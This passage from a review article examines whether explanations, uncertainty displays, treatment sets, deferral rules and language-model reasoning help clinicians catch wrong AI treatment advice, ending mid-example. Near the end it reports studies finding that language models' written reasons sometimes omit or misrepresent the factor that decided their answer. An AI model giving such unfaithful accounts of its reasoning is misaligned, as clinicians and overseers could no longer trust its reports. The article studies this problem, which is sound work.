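The researchers reasoned that if explanations help doctors reject unsafe advice, doctors should look at them more when the advice is unsafe. Cameras in the doctors' glasses recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The screen with the advice received 962 fixations on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. Each explanation received an average of 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The researchers attribute nearly all of the extra attention to the recommendation itself. They found no clear increase for the explanations, but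 calculated that their study was too small to detect one.

In the study, doctors rejected unsafe advice significantly more often than safe advice. The explanations may have had little to do with it, because most doctors would notice an extreme dose without help. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the study can't show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have rejected without them. The explanations also did not change with the dose, so they could not have helped doctors tell safe advice from unsafe advice. The study is therefore weak evidence against explanations in general, but it shows that doctors may reject bad advice for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

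### Antibiotics and blood products

Wrong advice on a more familiar decision may be easier to recognise. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) reports an experiment in which 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals read 12 vignettes about patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each patient could switch to oral treatment. For some patients, they saw advice from an AI system, with explanations available.

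Most decisions were much the same with and without the advice, and clinicians were able to recognise and ignore wrong advice. The explanations are unlikely to be the reason, because clinicians used them only 9% of the time. That would be about 23 uses in total if each clinician received advice on half of the vignettes. Comparing those decisions with the rest wouldn't give a fair estimate of the explanations' effect, because clinicians probably turned to an explanation when they were unsure or curious. A fair estimate would need a randomly chosen group who saw the advice without the explanations.

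*How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, from CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, presents the result as a challenge to concerns about over-reliance. That claim is too strong for a study of 42 clinicians and 12 vignettes. Where the advice had a significant effect, it made clinicians less likely to switch patients from intravenous treatment to tablets (odds ratio 0.13, interval 0.03 to 0.50). Staying on intravenous treatment is the wrong choice for a patient who is ready for tablets, though it can feel like the safe one. Clinicians may be better at resisting advice that seems risky than advice that seems cautious.

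*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) studied decisions about blood products before surgery. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians chose before and after seeing the software's advice, which came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with an explanation in clinical terms. On average, they moved about halfway towards the advice when it came alone, about 60% of the way with SHAP and over 70% with the clinical explanation. Among the most senior doctors, the shift rose from 34% with the advice alone to 73% with the clinical explanation.

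The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not accuracy, and its abstract mentions no deliberately wrong advice. The results therefore show only that a clinical explanation is more persuasive. If it is equally persuasive when the software is wrong, a hospital that adopts it would see more errors in those cases. The abstract's recommendation to treat these findings as a guide to best practice is premature until the explanation has been tested with wrong advice.

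### Diagnostic experiments with right and wrong advice

The fullest test comes from diagnosis, where researchers can compare each decision with a reference answer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw three vignettes with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without explanations, which were heat maps on the chest X-ray.

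Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each kind of prediction:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were slightly more accurate with explanations in both rows of the table, as expected if explanations help. But with the biased model, the improvement of 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded) had a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would restore less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model, and clinicians would still do better without the software. Heat maps are a crude explanation, as Ghassemi and colleagues argue, and a doctor can't tell from a heat map on an X-ray that the model is using the patient's age.

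Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a different kind of visual explanation with nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor. The participants estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had treated as similar.

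The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second drop wasn't significant, and participants might have improved with practice, because the explanation always came last. Individual changes ranged from a 7.1-day decrease in error to a 4.6-day increase, though some of that spread is probably chance. One participant whose error grew by 4.4 days had lost interest in the model after seeing its explanations and stopped looking at its estimates.

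Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. They counted a decision as appropriate if the participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own, or did not move towards it when it was worse. The rate was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. This combined rate can rise even if participants become worse at rejecting bad estimates. The model's average error on its own was only 9.4 days, so its estimate was usually better than the participant's, and a participant who followed it every time would have scored well. Determining whether explanations improved safety requires separate acceptance rates for better and worse estimates.

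Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to improve more, whereas the intensive care doctors' ratings were unrelated to their behaviour. Age, experience and attitudes to AI did not clearly predict who would benefit.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that informed a working group of the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. Eight clinicians judged whether ten synthetic patients were at high risk of a heart attack, first alone and then with a neural network's prediction and explanations. The network was wrong about two of the ten. The paper reports that trust and accuracy rose overall, but that over-reliance on the network's suggestions raised safety concerns.

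The rise in accuracy doesn't show that the explanations helped, because clinicians could have improved just by copying the network's answers. Before seeing any advice, most of the clinicians had rated four of the five low-risk patients as high-risk, while the network classified four of those five correctly. The pilot had no unexplained predictions for comparison and only 16 decisions about wrong predictions, so it can suggest problems to study but can't measure them.

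### Why wrong advice can have convincing reasons

An explanation can protect a patient from wrong advice only if the clinician notices something wrong in the explanation and acts on it. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but a poor explanation had as much influence as a good one. The participants may have taken the presence of any explanation as a sign that the advice was sound.

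In the antidepressant study, when the advice was wrong, clinicians scored an average of 0.311 with the placebo explanation, an empty statement about diagnosis codes, and 0.298 with no explanation. If any explanation at all made clinicians more compliant, the placebo should have lowered their scores. There was no sign of this effect, though the margin of error was wide.

A doctor who checks an explanation against medical knowledge can also be misled, because a wrong output can come with correct reasons. In a workshop before the MHRA pilot, the experts examined a patient whom the network had wrongly classed as high-risk with 97% confidence. The explanation listed age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and high weight. These are all real risk factors, and the experts accepted them as clinically valid.

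Clinicians often check explanations against their own experience. Many of the professionals Haas and colleagues interviewed liked SHAP because it agreed with their clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most and was reassured to see it ranked first. But a model can rely on the right marker and still produce the wrong risk estimate, so such agreement is weak evidence that the output is correct.

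Explanations can reveal some causes of wrong advice better than others. An explanation that mentions kidney function could lead a clinician to repeat a doubtful blood test, but it would not show that nobody had recorded frailty. Explanations might therefore help a lot in an experiment with mistyped or outdated inputs and not at all in one with hidden confounding, and neither result would apply to the other kind of error.

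The antidepressant study used another kind of wrong advice. The vignette mentioned the patient's heart disease, so a clinician who knew the guidelines could reject venlafaxine without knowing anything about the model. A reminder of the prescribing rule might be more useful here than an explanation of how the software reached its answer. The scores with wrong advice are consistent with this, at 0.327 with prescribing rules and 0.262 with patient features, but the difference falls just short of significance on the published intervals.

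### Crude explanations and small samples

A fair objection is that these experiments tested poor explanations. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a list of important characteristics is at the lower end of what cognitive scientists would consider a full explanation. Jacobs and colleagues attached simulated explanations to simulated advice, so clinicians could not inspect a real model's reasoning. Of the treatment experiments that included wrong advice, only the antibiotic study used working software with its own explanations, and clinicians rarely looked at those explanations.

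The way explanations are presented may also account for some of the disappointing results. In the QCancer study by Rago and colleagues, an explanation's format often mattered more than its content. Nicolson and colleagues note that none of their participants had used heat maps to analyse images before, and that sonographers normally work with measurements and anatomical landmarks. They suggest training clinicians to use explanations, linking explanations to clinical guidelines, and designing software that makes users examine the explanation before they answer.

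These are reasonable things to try, but better presentation could also make wrong advice more persuasive. Clinicians preferred and followed the clinical explanation in the blood-product study, but its effect on how they respond to wrong advice is still unknown. Measuring attitudes won't answer that question. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a model's output made no significant difference to professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding, but even a large improvement in all three would not have shown that they rejected more wrong advice.

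The complaint about small samples is also justified. Few of the experiments collected many decisions on wrong advice:

| Experiment | Clinicians | Decisions on advice known to be wrong | Advice also shown without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | 220 | Up to 880 | Yes |
| Intensive care doses, 2023 | 86 | None | Yes |
| Intensive care doses, 2024 | 19 | 38 | No |
| Antibiotic switching | 42 | Some | No |
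| Blood products | 63 | None mentioned | Yes |
| Respiratory failure (diagnosis) | 457 | Up to 1,371 | Yes |
| Fetal age (diagnosis) | 10 | Varied by participant | Yes, but always first |
| Heart attack risk (diagnosis) | 8 | 16 | No |

Only the antidepressant and respiratory failure studies combined a large number of wrong recommendations with a fair comparison. The results of both are compatible with a modest benefit from explanations, and those of the antidepressant study are also compatible with modest harm. Neither study supports a developer's claim that an explanation will protect patients from the software's mistakes. The objection that the tested explanations were crude doesn't support that claim for current products either, because Nagendran and colleagues describe lists of important characteristics as widespread in medical studies, and SHAP charts are a version of the same idea.

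A better experiment is feasible. Researchers could collect real mistakes from a recommender whose advice they can check, show each one to clinicians with and without the explanation the software actually produced, and report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Detecting a 10-point benefit would require 3,100 decisions, or about 260 clinicians making 12 each. Jacobs and colleagues recruited 240 clinicians in two days, giving each a $20 gift card.

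## Showing uncertainty, offering several options and withholding advice

A clinician who reads an explanation still has to work out whether the recommendation might be wrong. A recommender can instead show its uncertainty directly. When it is uncertain, it can also offer several treatments or give no recommendation.

Suppose 950 patients like the example patient took drug A and only 50 took drug B. The estimated benefit of B is still 6 percentage points, but its standard error is 5.1 points. The software could present this in several ways:

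| Approach | What the clinician might see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 88% chance that B has the lower average risk | How much lower |
| Interval | 6 fewer bad outcomes per 100 on B, with a 95% range from 16 fewer to 4 more | Which values in the range are most likely |
| Verbal label | B is probably better | The size of the benefit and of the doubt |
| Record on similar cases | In similar trial participants, the predicted benefit was 6 points and the observed benefit 4 | Whether this patient differs from them |
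| Set of options | B or C | How the two compare, unless the software adds figures |
| No advice | Too few similar patients have taken B | Which drug the estimate favours |

A confidence percentage can be ambiguous. If there is an 88% probability that treatment B is better on average for a group of patients, and 86% of those patients will do well on B, a display that said only "87% confident" could refer to either figure. A verbal label such as "probably" avoids false precision, but one developer might use it above 60% and another above 90%. An interval for the benefit shows both its estimated size and how uncertain it is.

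### Confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinical software report how well it performed on earlier cases like the current one. The article relies on a controlled study of 272 people, in which showing accuracy on similar cases improved decisions but showing overall accuracy did not.

The participants were not clinicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly describes the same study, since the two papers share four authors and report the same number of participants and groups. The study recruited American adults online and asked them to use facts such as age, education and working hours to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people and learned after every answer whether it was correct.

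Four groups saw a model's prediction, which was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and a fifth worked without the model. One group saw only the prediction. Another was also told beforehand that the model was 80% accurate, and a third saw the model's confidence in each prediction. For the fourth, the researchers trained a decision tree to group cases by how likely the model was to be wrong. This group saw the model's accuracy among people in the same branch of the tree, alongside the overall 80%.

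Participants without the model were right 78.0% of the time. They did significantly better when they saw the model's prediction with confidence scores (82.5%) or with its accuracy on similar cases (81.5%), but not when they saw the prediction alone (79.0%) or with the model's overall accuracy (79.6%).

However, the researchers recruited the group without the model separately rather than assigning people to it at random. A fairer comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. In the published figures, the gain from similar-case accuracy was 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 6, and the gain from confidence scores was 3.5 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

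The researchers chose the model's eight mistakes so that its confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. The table shows how each display changed the odds of following the prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone, with 1 meaning no change.

| Display | Right prediction | Wrong, with low confidence | Wrong, with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
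| Confidence score | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Showing the model's overall accuracy seems to have made people follow it a little more whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions were not significant. Showing a confidence score or the model's accuracy on similar cases helped people reject its low-confidence mistakes, but made them more likely to accept its high-confidence ones. When the AI was wrong but confident, the odds of accepting its prediction were nearly twice as high with similar-case accuracy as with no such information. They were lower than with a confidence score, but not significantly. Gurney and colleagues nevertheless call similar-case accuracy especially valuable in this situation.

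The benefit of these displays therefore depends on the share of a system's mistakes that it makes with high confidence. Behzad and colleagues fixed that share at half, but it could be much higher in a recommender with hidden confounding.

The display would also need changes before it could be used for treatment decisions. The model's accuracy among similar people is easy to calculate when their incomes are known, but nobody knows which drug was best for each earlier patient. A recommender could compare predicted with observed benefit in similar trial participants, but that comparison is imprecise even in a trial of 1,000 people, so the display would need to show the comparison's margin of error.

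*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment outside medicine, in which people solved reasoning problems with help from an AI system. They recovered from the system's wrong answers 37.5% of the time when they saw a predicted probability and 16.2% of the time when they saw an explanation written by a language model. They also agreed with fewer of its right answers when they saw the probability, 75.8% compared with 84.2% for the explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the displays, including one that showed only the answer.

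### Tracing uncertainty to a patient characteristic

A confidence score gives the clinician no hint about what to check. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, propose a method called egRUE that divides a model's uncertainty among the patient's characteristics. It works like this:

1. A neural network compresses the patient's characteristics into a short summary and makes its prediction from that summary.
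2. An additional network tries to reconstruct the original characteristics from the summary.
3. The software multiplies the reconstruction error for each characteristic by that characteristic's share of the prediction, according to a feature attribution method.
4. The sum of these products is the patient's uncertainty score, and each product is one characteristic's contribution.

The networks should reconstruct familiar kinds of patients well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The weights keep an unusual value from raising the score if the prediction barely depends on that value.

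In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The prediction's uncertainty score was 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48 and sex 0.24. An oncologist who saw this said doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. This response is useful, but the oncologist had to identify the missing detail because the method can attribute uncertainty only to characteristics already in the record. For the same reason, it could not reveal that nobody had assessed frailty.

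The researchers tested egRUE on four diagnostic datasets. On the two that used patient characteristics instead of images, it was hardly better at identifying wrong predictions than entropy, a standard measure calculated from the predicted probabilities. Its AUC was 0.835 against 0.814 for lung cancer, and both methods reached 0.812 for colorectal cancer. It was much better than the other methods at recognising retinal scans from another source, with an AUC of 0.961 against 0.742 for the next best. The paper's proof that the score bounds the prediction error assumes a linear network with invertible layers. No such bound could hold in general for treatment outcomes, which depend partly on chance.

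In the user study, which concerned diagnosis, five medical experts each looked at nine images of blood cells. For each image, they saw the model's classification and uncertainty score, said how far they agreed, and then saw which parts of the image made the model uncertain. Three classifications were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty.

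Before the explanation, the experts agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. But half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so experts who relied entirely on the scores would have agreed with them in 15 of the 30 responses. The experts may have followed misleading scores rather than ignored them.

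After the explanation, the experts tended to report more confidence in right classifications and less in wrong ones made with high uncertainty. When the model was wrong with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and confidence in the wrong answer rose in four of 15 responses. Those experts said the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. In the income study, too, information about uncertainty helped least with confident mistakes. The study of egRUE can't show that it would improve decisions, because it had only five experts, no comparison group and only self-reported changes in confidence.

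Larger experiments with clinicians are feasible. For *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster, Mahmood and Huang (2024) recruited 220 physicians to read chest X-rays and varied the AI system's confidence, accuracy and explanations. But that experiment was also about diagnosis, where the researchers could label advice as correct or incorrect.

### Radiotherapy doses shown with their uncertainty

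Only one of these experiments on uncertainty displays concerns treatment. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) studied ARCliDS, software that recommends how to change a patient's radiation dose partway through treatment. A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour but also more likely to damage healthy tissue.

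Nine clinicians each assessed eight patients with lung cancer, and eight each assessed nine patients with liver cancer, all from past records. For each patient, they chose a dose unaided, then saw the software's advice and chose again. The advice included a recommended dose and the predicted chances of tumour control and complications across a range of doses. The software also showed the uncertainty of the recommendation and the predictions, estimated from the spread of outputs across an ensemble of models.

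Clinicians changed 41 of 72 doses for lung cancer (57%) and 34 of 72 for liver cancer (47%), mostly towards the recommendation. Two of the nine clinicians who assessed lung patients changed no doses. One of them explained that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the uncertainty display, because every clinician saw it with every recommendation. Some might also have changed their dose simply because they were asked twice. Nobody knew the best dose for these patients, so the researchers scored the changes using the software's own predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer. This small improvement may not be real, because a clinician who moves towards the software's preferred dose will tend to score better on its predictions.

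Clinicians agreed with each other slightly more after receiving the advice. Niraula and colleagues attribute this to less uncertainty in the decision, but clinicians who all move towards the same recommendation will agree more even if the recommendation is wrong.

The clinicians' written comments are more informative about the display. In the lung cases, they were mainly concerned that the predicted risk of complications barely rose over a wide range of doses and that its error bars were small. They could not have noticed that the model looked too certain if it had shown only a dose.

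Some clinicians used the predictions to choose a dose other than the recommended one. For one liver patient, a clinician noted that predicted tumour control was almost the same at every dose, suggested that the patient might skip the last two sessions, and cut the dose per session from 7 to 4 gray, where the software had recommended 4.2. This would be sensible if the doses really were equivalent, but the software was trained on 99 liver patients, 95 of whom had their tumours controlled. With only four failures in the training data, a model may predict nearly the same result for every dose even if some doses work better.

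### Sets of nearly equal treatments

A recommender can identify decisions in which several treatments appear about equally good. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) presents a set-valued policy, which returns every action whose estimated value is close to the best. The clinician and patient can then choose among them based on factors the estimates leave out.

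Suppose the risk of a bad outcome is 14% on drug B, 15% on C, 18% on D and 20% on A. The chances of avoiding it are then 86%, 85%, 82% and 80%. With a 5% margin, the set includes B, C and D, because each has at least a 0.95 × 86% = 81.7% chance of avoiding the bad outcome. If B often causes nausea and C doesn't, many patients would accept a risk one percentage point higher to avoid the nausea.

Choosing the margin is a judgement about what matters. At 5%, the set includes D, which leads to four more bad outcomes per 100 than B. At 2%, it would include only B and C. Both margins leave out A, which a patient who cares a great deal about side effects might still prefer. Listing each drug's risk would help, because a clinician who sees only "B, C or D" may assume the three are equally good.

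For a sequence of doses, small losses can add up. If a policy allowed a 5% loss at each of 18 steps and the clinician always chose the worst permitted dose, the final value could fall to 0.95¹⁸, or 40%, of the best possible. Tang and colleagues therefore judge each action by assuming that the clinician will later choose the worst action in every set:

value of action a in state s = expected reward now + γ × average over next states s′ of the lowest value in the set for s′

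Here γ is the discount factor, for example 0.99. The set for state s contains each action whose value is at least (1 − ζ) times the best value achievable from that state, where ζ is the margin. This rule would exclude some doses that look acceptable if all later doses are assumed to be ideal.

The researchers prove that a unique policy of this kind exists when rewards are never negative and a patient can't return to an earlier state. Neither condition holds in their sepsis data, where death has a reward of −100 and patients can return to earlier states. They applied the method to 20,940 patients using the same 750-state design as the AI Clinician, but with fluid levels that a critical care physician considered more realistic. At a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one acceptable action.

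The researchers estimated the value of both policies with two methods. The single best policy scored 91.6 or 92.2, depending on the method, and the policy that offers sets of treatments scored 84.3 or 89.7. Since 2 points of value correspond to about one percentage point of mortality, offering the extra choice would lead to between 1 and 4 more deaths per 100 patients. The researchers acknowledge that these estimates have the usual weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

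Healthier patients had more options on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of dose matters less when a patient is stable, but the definition of the margin could also produce this pattern. If expected mortality is 5%, the value is 90 and a 5% margin permits about 2.3 extra deaths per 100 patients. If expected mortality is 40%, the value is 20 and the same margin permits 0.5. The researchers wanted a stricter standard for sicker patients, so they should expect those patients to have fewer options.

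In some sets, very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors counted as nearly equal to giving neither. The researchers suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference, but confounding or a lack of similar patients could also explain the result. A clinician offered both options would have good reason to doubt the software.

Tang and colleagues did not test their sets with clinicians. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores even though the other four drugs on the list were reasonable. A set without a ranking might avoid drawing attention to one bad option, but that needs testing.

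Conformal prediction can also produce a set of several drugs, but some of them may be poor choices. For example, if developers build the sets to contain an expert panel's preferred drug in 90% of cases, a set of three means that the software couldn't determine which one the panel would choose. A set-valued policy is meant to include only good options, although the estimates behind it may be uncertain. When drugs are nearly equal, a clinician can reasonably let the patient's preferences decide, but may need more information before choosing from a conformal set.

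### Withholding the least certain advice

Software can also withhold advice when its uncertainty is too high, an approach researchers call selective prediction. Suppose experts have agreed on the best treatment in 1,000 cases, and a system's advice matches theirs in 800. The system then withholds advice in the 300 cases where it is least certain. Its advice would have been right in 180 of those (60%), so it is right in 620 of the remaining 700, and its accuracy rises from 80% to 89%.

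Patients benefit only if clinicians do better than the withheld advice would have done. If they follow all the advice they receive, the total number of right decisions depends on their accuracy in the 300 withheld cases:

| Clinicians' accuracy in withheld cases | Right decisions in those cases | Total out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 770 |
| 60% | 180 | 800 |
| 70% | 210 | 830 |

A clinician's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on these 300 cases, because cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for people. A clinician who is right 70% of the time overall might be right in only 50% of these.

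The break-even point also changes if clinicians don't always follow the advice. Suppose they reject some of the wrong advice in these cases and are right 66% of the time when they see the advice. Withholding it then helps only if they are right more than 66% of the time without it. To test this, researchers would have to randomise whether clinicians see the advice in uncertain cases.

The 700 remaining cases still include 80 mistakes, which the system made with relatively high confidence. Clinicians who know that the software withholds doubtful advice may check the rest less carefully. If they caught 30 fewer of these mistakes as a result, this would cancel the gain from being right in 70% of the withheld cases. In the income study, a high confidence score made people more likely to accept wrong predictions, which suggests that this danger is real.

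A developer can make almost any system look accurate by having it withhold advice more often. An accuracy of 89% therefore means little without the share of cases in which the system gives advice, which is 70% here. Under the strictest settings, SAFER gave advice in almost no cases.

The software may also withhold advice more often for certain groups of patients. If few people over 80 have taken drug B, it may rarely advise on patients of that age, and their clinicians will get the least help. That is better than confident advice based on hardly any data, but a hospital should know which patients the software leaves out and why.

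### Learning when to defer to the clinician

Selective prediction considers only how uncertain the software is. Learning to defer also takes account of how well clinicians do in similar cases. For a patient with recorded characteristics x, the software hands over the decision if:

P(clinician is right | x) > P(software is right | x)

Suppose the 300 uncertain cases consist of two equal groups. In the first, the software is right 50% of the time and clinicians 70%. In the second, the software is right 70% of the time and clinicians 50%. Withholding advice in all 300 cases doesn't increase the number of correct decisions, because clinicians and software both average 60%. If the software defers only in the first group, the total number of correct decisions rises from 800 to 830.

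The software may also defer when it is fairly confident. If it is right in 85 of 100 cases of some kind and clinicians are right in 95, deferring to the clinicians gets 10 more cases right. Developers can train the recommendation and the deferral rule together, so that training focuses on the cases the model will not defer.

Choosing which cases the software should pass to clinicians requires data on how clinicians decide in each kind of case. Those data may not apply to a new hospital, or to the same hospital after its staff change. Clinicians may also decide differently once they know the software has passed a case to them.

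For treatment, developers also have to define what counts as a right decision. Without an agreed standard, they have to compare patients' expected outcomes under the clinician's choice with those under the recommendation. Outcomes under the recommendation are missing whenever the clinician chose differently, so hidden confounding can bias the estimate. Hidden confounding is also a common reason for the software to defer to clinicians, who may know something about the patient that it doesn't.

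Combining trial data with records from ordinary care could help identify when software should defer to clinicians. Suppose a trial finds that 20% of patients of a certain kind do badly on drug A and 14% on drug B, but in ordinary care, where clinicians choose between the two, only 12% do badly. If the patients are comparable and their other care is the same, clinicians must be using information that the trial didn't record, such as frailty, to choose the right drug for each person. Software that recommended B to all of these patients would make their care worse, so it should defer to clinicians instead.

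## Language models that recommend treatment and give reasons

Frailty may be missing from a patient's coded data but mentioned in a doctor's notes. A language model can read those notes alongside a guideline and write its advice in ordinary prose, with reasons and references. Developers don't need to build a separate model for each choice between drugs, and clinicians can ask follow-up questions. However, a model can write equally fluent reasons for good and bad advice.

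### From a patient's record to written advice

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It first learns to do this on a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further, using examples of good answers and people's ratings. A system that advises on treatment typically works like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, the clinician's question and parts of the patient's record.
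2. A search program finds passages in guidelines and papers that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval.
3. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text.
4. The third step repeats until the answer is complete, including its reasons and references.

A language model can recommend a treatment and give reasons without estimating the patient's outcome on each drug. A figure in its answer, such as a 6-percentage-point reduction in risk with drug B, might come from a retrieved trial, from similar text in the training data, or from neither. Even a figure copied correctly from a trial is usually an average over the trial's participants.

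Retrieval can miss information the model needs. For example, a guideline may recommend a drug on one page and warn against it in severe kidney disease on another. If the search finds only the first page, the model may summarise it accurately and still recommend a harmful drug for a patient with severe kidney disease.

Retrieval also cannot find studies that nobody has done. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model, retrieval-augmented generation* (2025) compared several systems. OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based tool for clinicians, performed well when relevant studies existed. When there were none, ChatRWD, which generates new evidence from patient data, gave actionable results for 52% of questions, compared with less than 10% for the other systems. Actionable results can still be wrong, because hidden confounding can bias a new analysis of patient records just as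 it can bias an existing one.

### Why written reasons may not be the real ones

A language model generates the explanation for its recommendation one token at a time, just as it generates the recommendation. It doesn't look up which parts of the calculation produced the recommendation. Reasons written before the recommendation can influence it, because each new token depends on the earlier text, but reasons written afterward can't. Even when the reasons come first, the recommendation may also depend on something in the prompt that they leave out.

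Suppose a patient's record contains a note from the clinician's colleague about starting drug B. The model recommends drug B and gives normal kidney function as the reason. If a developer deletes the note and the model then recommends drug A, the note affected the recommendation and the explanation was incomplete. The clinician might have taken the advice as an independent second opinion when it partly repeated the colleague's opinion.

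In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had one language model alter individual facts in a question, measured how much each change affected another model's answer, and compared the results with the facts that the second model's explanation presented as important. On medical questions, they found that some explanations misrepresented which evidence had influenced the answer.

Models trained to reason at length before answering have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, which shows that even long reasoning can omit the factor that decided the answer. The questions weren't about treatment, and newer models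 have replaced both, so the percentages may not apply to current medical software.

Unfaithful reasons, which don't reflect how the model reached its advice, can still be useful. If a model writes that drug B is unsafe below a certain level of kidney function, the clinician can look this up and check the patient's blood test. A feature attribution offers no such argument to check. But clinicians may be misled if they take a sound argument as evidence that the model is reliable, because it might give the same advice to the next patient, for whom the argument doesn't hold.

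### Whether cited sources support the advice

References offer a limited way to check the advice without knowing how the model produced it. A cited paper may exist but be irrelevant, and a relevant paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Even if it does, the study may have excluded patients like the one being treated.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These figures are approximate because the researchers used another language model to judge support, and it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

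Citations did better in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), a study of real treatment questions from an Israeli hospital. When trained researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, 86% of the citations were relevant, compared with 99% when physicians questioned the systems themselves. The two groups of answers concerned different patients, so the gap doesn't show that physicians are better at questioning the software. A citation counted as relevant if the source matched the text and provided information about the clinical problem, which is a looser standard than requiring the source to prove each statement.

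### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to find out how confident a language model is in its advice is to ask it for a percentage. The model generates this number as text, just as it generates the advice, so "90%" might reflect how people write about similar decisions. The percentage has no built-in connection to how often the advice is right, but developers can treat it as a score and check its calibration.

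Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. For a multiple-choice question, this could be the probability of the letter B. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer 0.12, even if both recommend the same drug. Developers often use the average per token instead, but that average gives as much weight to "the" as to the name of the drug.

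Token probabilities can also be misleading when the reasons come first. Once the model has written three sentences in favour of drug B, the token for "B" may have a probability of 0.98. That figure shows how well the recommendation follows from those sentences, but doesn't account for the possibility that the model might have argued for A on another run.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so the software has to group them by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate:

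semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in a group. The result is 0 if all answers mean the same thing and rises as the answers spread over more groups.

### One patient and ten answers

Suppose a patient with type 2 diabetes already takes metformin, but their blood sugar is still too high. A doctor asks which drug to add, and the software puts the question to the model ten times:

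| Recommended drug | Drug class | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Empagliflozin | SGLT2 inhibitor | 3 |
| Dapagliflozin | SGLT2 inhibitor | 2 |
| No drug named | SGLT2 inhibitor | 1 |
| Semaglutide | GLP-1 receptor agonist | 2 |
| Sitagliptin | DPP-4 inhibitor | 1 |
| Gliclazide | Sulfonylurea | 1 |

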